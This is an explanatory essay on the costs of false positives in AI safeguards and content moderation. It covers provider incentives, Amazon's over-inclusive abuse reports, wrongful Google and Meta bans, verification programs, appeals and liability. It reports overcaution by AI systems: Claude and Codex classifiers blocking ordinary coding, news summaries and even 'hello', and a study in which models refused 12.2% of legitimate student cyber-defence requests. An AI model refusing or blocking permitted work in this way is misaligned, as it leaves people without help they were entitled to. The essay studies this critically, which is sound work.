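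Protecting innocent users conflicts with protecting potential victims when a provider suspects that someone is planning a mass-casualty attack. Blackstone's ratio, which says it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, is a poor guide here. Ten burglars who go free might do limited further damage, but one person who releases a dangerous virus could kill thousands. Authorities can reduce the conflict by acting in stages. A trained investigator who quietly checks whether the person works at a vaccine laboratory does an innocent user far less harm than officers who search their home, so the threshold for the check can be much lower than for the search. This does not justify a low threshold for reporting people over minor fraud.

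### What providers have reason to do

A provider will probably set its threshold based on what errors cost *it*. Suppose a false positive actually costs $2 and a miss $1,000.

| Provider | Its cost per false positive | Its cost per miss | Its best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the full cost of both errors | $2 | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| Punished only for misses | $0.01 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |
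| Loses only customers | $0.50 | $0 | Never flags anything |

The second provider blocks far too much and the third far too little, even if both have the same excellent software. Real companies are somewhere in between. A provider can lose business because of false positives. For example, in the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor, a reply advised a blocked user to switch models and suggested two from Anthropic's rivals.

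A mandate weakens that pressure if it makes every provider run a similar classifier, because customers then gain little by switching. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advises the US Commerce Department, argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that companies now face pressure to make every US model block too much so that the government won't single it out. Her argument fits the incentives, but she gives no error rates showing that other companies have done this.

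Amazon's case is clearer evidence of a company passing the burden of errors to someone else. US law requires a provider to report apparent child sexual exploitation once the provider has actual knowledge of it, as Chiu (2026), San Francisco's city attorney, explained in a letter to Meta. The reports go to a tipline at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 reports marked "Generative AI", which the press took as evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse images.

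Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train AI models for copies of known abuse images, and none of the resulting reports involved AI-made images, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. A spokesperson said Amazon had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Reports to NCMEC's tipline from Amazon's AI division rose from about 84 a day to over 2,000, and they didn't include the file or even its fingerprint. NCMEC said it learned of the false positives only a week before the story came out in January 2026.

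Extra reports presumably cost Amazon very little, but they took time from people who look for abused children. Meta acknowledged in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that in many countries tipline reports can arrive faster than police can assess them. When that happens, a false positive can cause police to miss a real case, because it takes up time an officer could have spent on a real report.

### Complaints about Claude and GPT models

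Users complained a lot about blocked requests in 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted over 30 reports in April on the public issue tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* counted at least ten substantive reports between April and July for Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

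These counts aren't error rates. Suppose Claude Code users sent 100 million harmless requests in April. If one in ten blocked users complained, 30 complaints would mean 300 false positives, a rate of 0.0003%. If only one in 1,000 did, they would mean 30,000, or 0.03%. For the same reason, the counts can't show whether Claude or GPT makes more mistakes.

Complaints can show what kinds of mistakes a classifier makes. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5's classifier switched him to a weaker model at the start of nearly every session, even when his only input was "hello!". His false positive rate was close to 100%, though the rate for other users may have been different.

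Loukides, who writes about technology for the publisher O'Reilly, had used Claude for months to summarize the day's technology news. Claude stopped because the tool's description of one news site included the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Loukides removed the phrase, but the original session kept returning the same error, so one false positive made the whole conversation unusable.

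In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were building. Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic says ordinary users are allowed to find vulnerabilities in their own code and patch known ones, so this block appears to be a false positive even by its own rules.

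OpenAI made a similar mistake on 9 July, when it changed the instructions for the part of Codex that reviews risky actions. Codex then treated ordinary uploads of code to private storage as data theft, and OpenAI reversed the change four days later. After repeated flags, OpenAI may also send all requests from a user's account to a weaker model until the user verifies their identity or the restriction expires (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). In August, OpenAI changed how its cyber-capable models interact with Codex's approval system (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*).

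### Who gets flagged most

At least one study has measured how often AI models refuse legitimate security work. In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computers against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests for help that students had made to AI models. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

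| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

These figures describe how 2024 models themselves replied, so they aren't false positive rates for today's separate classifiers. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals. But the gap between tasks is large, and the models refused the students most often on the work that mattered most during an attack.

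Saying they had permission seemed to make students more likely to be refused. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the rest. That comparison could mislead, because students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive. When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization deserves less weight because, judging from the paper's other averages, only about ten requests had both.

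AI-text detectors were an earlier example of uneven errors. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%.

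Detectors did much better in a 2024 study by Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS, who trained them on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The researchers found near-perfect accuracy and no sign of bias against non-native speakers. This shows that developers can avoid the bias if they train and test on writing by the people concerned, but general-purpose detectors may not have improved as much, because the ETS detectors only had to handle one kind of essay.

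### Wrongful reports and lost accounts

In February 2021 two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, photographed infections on their young sons' genitals because medical staff had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse. According to EFF, Google reported both men without telling them, and local police investigated.

The San Francisco father, Mark, appealed and Google rejected the appeal. The police obtained a warrant for everything in his Google account, including his messages, searches and location history, and concluded that he had committed no crime. He sent Google the police report, but it still refused to restore the account, according to DIYPhotography's *Google flags medical photos of children as “sexual abuse”*. Gizmodo reports that he lost his emails and the record of his son's first years, along with the phone number he needed for the security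 codes that let him into other accounts.

Google filed over 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Nobody outside Google knows how many were mistakes. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about 270 people would have wrongly lost their accounts that year.

Similar cases still happen. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after *The New York Times* intervened.

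Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the *Times* asked about. That may well be true, but the 13% is relative to human error. If human moderators would have wrongly banned 100,000 people, tools that make 13% fewer mistakes would still wrongly ban 87,000.

### Verified access for professionals

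Providers can reduce the harm from false positives by blocking less when they know who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a trial of this that began in February 2026. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. Anthropic also has a program for life scientists.

Verification lowers p, the probability that a request is harmful. A request to test an exploit might have a 1% chance of being harmful if it comes from a stranger and a 0.01% chance if it comes from a verified security company. With a refusal threshold of 0.02%, the provider should refuse the stranger and help the company.

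To justify the lower figure, the provider needs evidence that verified users rarely misuse the model and that attackers can't easily take over their accounts. Anthropic asks applicants to accept security controls, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest level requires a phishing-resistant login method. It also retains users' data to look for misuse, with exceptions for some organizations.

These conditions exclude people with legitimate needs. Individuals need a paid plan and can get only the lowest of Anthropic's three levels. A decision can take seven business days, which is too long to help during an attack. Anthropic may refuse organizations because they work in certain countries or mainly serve the military or police. The engineer in techtipsy's account objected to handing over a passport and giving up data protections just to fix a product, and pointed out that criminals can use models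 without safeguards.

Verification can also fail for technical reasons. SC Media reports that Claude didn't recognize approved exemptions when users connected through the API, which software developers use. One Codex user reported that false positives had blocked the verification process.

Even a perfect program helps only those who join. A regulator should therefore ask for separate false positive rates for verified and unverified users.

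### A weaker model instead of a refusal

A false positive harms users less when the system switches to a weaker model than when it refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest, but users apparently kept much of the benefit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting every refusal as a failure cut Fable 5's score from 93% to 56%.

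A provider that diverts requests to a weaker model should measure how much worse that model does on the requests its classifier actually diverts, and should also test it for dangerous answers. This approach doesn't work for every product, since a 3D printer, for example, can't substitute a slightly worse version of a part that its classifier blocks.

### Notice and appeal

Users can appeal a block only if they know about it, but making a safeguard visible may lead to more false positives. Anthropic first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards because visible ones "can be probed", while hidden ones could be narrower and have very few false positives, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). ClaudeDevs' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* records that when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it told developers to expect more false positives while it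 improved the classifiers.

That is a reason to keep the exact rule secret, but a weak reason to hide the block itself. A user who doesn't know that a safeguard has made an answer worse may rely on that answer.

An appeal also has to be able to change the result. In March 2026, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion. She ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people have petitioned Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. EU law already bars platforms from deciding such complaints by automated means alone.

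An auditor can check whether appeals work by having experts judge a random sample of rejected appeals. If 200 of 1,000 rejected appeals came from innocent users, the process is failing, even if it answers quickly. The auditor should also sample people who never appealed.

Appeals come too late for the most serious errors. Google could have restored Mark's account, but it couldn't undo the police search. A person needs to check the evidence before a report goes to the authorities, and the provider should have to send a correction to everyone who received a mistaken report.

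### Compensation and liability

Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, gave Meta's Muse AI agent access to his business's Facebook pages. Meta's moderation system apparently took the agent for a hacker and disabled the pages. Thomas claims to have lost at least $25,000 worth of work and is suing for $75,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026). The losses are harder to value in the case of Emma Shapiro, an artist whose Instagram account Meta deleted. She is taking legal action over the loss of an archive, an audience and professional visibility, according to Dawson's *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (2026).

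To win compensation, a user generally has to show that the decision was wrong and caused the loss. This requires records that only the provider has, so a right to compensation must come with a duty on the provider to keep and disclose them.

Lawsuits won't deal with small losses. In the earlier example, 50,000 false flags a day at $2 each cost users $100,000 a day, but nobody goes to court over $2. A regulator could instead charge the provider $2 per false positive, using an independent audit of flagged items to estimate the number. The provider would then have a reason to fix even errors that nobody complains about.

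A provider charged for each false flag would also need to face a penalty for misses, or it would avoid the charge by never flagging anything. If a miss costs the public $1,000 and the regulator discovers only one in ten, the penalty for each discovered miss has to be $10,000 to match the expected harm. Regulators rarely know what share they discover, so they can't set this penalty precisely. But unlimited liability for every miss would push providers back toward blocking almost everything.

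### A defence for using an accredited tool

Lawmakers could protect a provider from liability for misses if it ran an accredited classifier at the accredited threshold. Providers would then have much less reason to block more than the standard requires, and a small company could rely on the accreditor's tests instead of paying for its own.

The value of the defence depends on the accreditation. If the standard sets no maximum for either error rate, as in Ofcom's May draft, a provider could use a tool that flags 5% of harmless items and still be fully protected. The accreditor would need to have measured both rates for the version in use, on traffic similar to the provider's.

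The defence could also make providers complacent. A provider that learns of a new jailbreak might leave the accredited version alone because changing it would risk losing the defence. The law could end the defence if a provider knows of a serious weakness and fails to report or repair it within a set time.

Protecting providers from claims over false positives is harder to justify. US law already shields them from most lawsuits over reports to NCMEC's tipline, unless they act recklessly or with malice (18 U.S.C. § 2258B). This encourages reporting, but it leaves someone in Mark's position with little chance of compensation. If a government requires a classifier and also protects the provider that runs it, a wrongly accused user may have nobody to sue. The government should then compensate the user itself or make providers pay into a fund that does.
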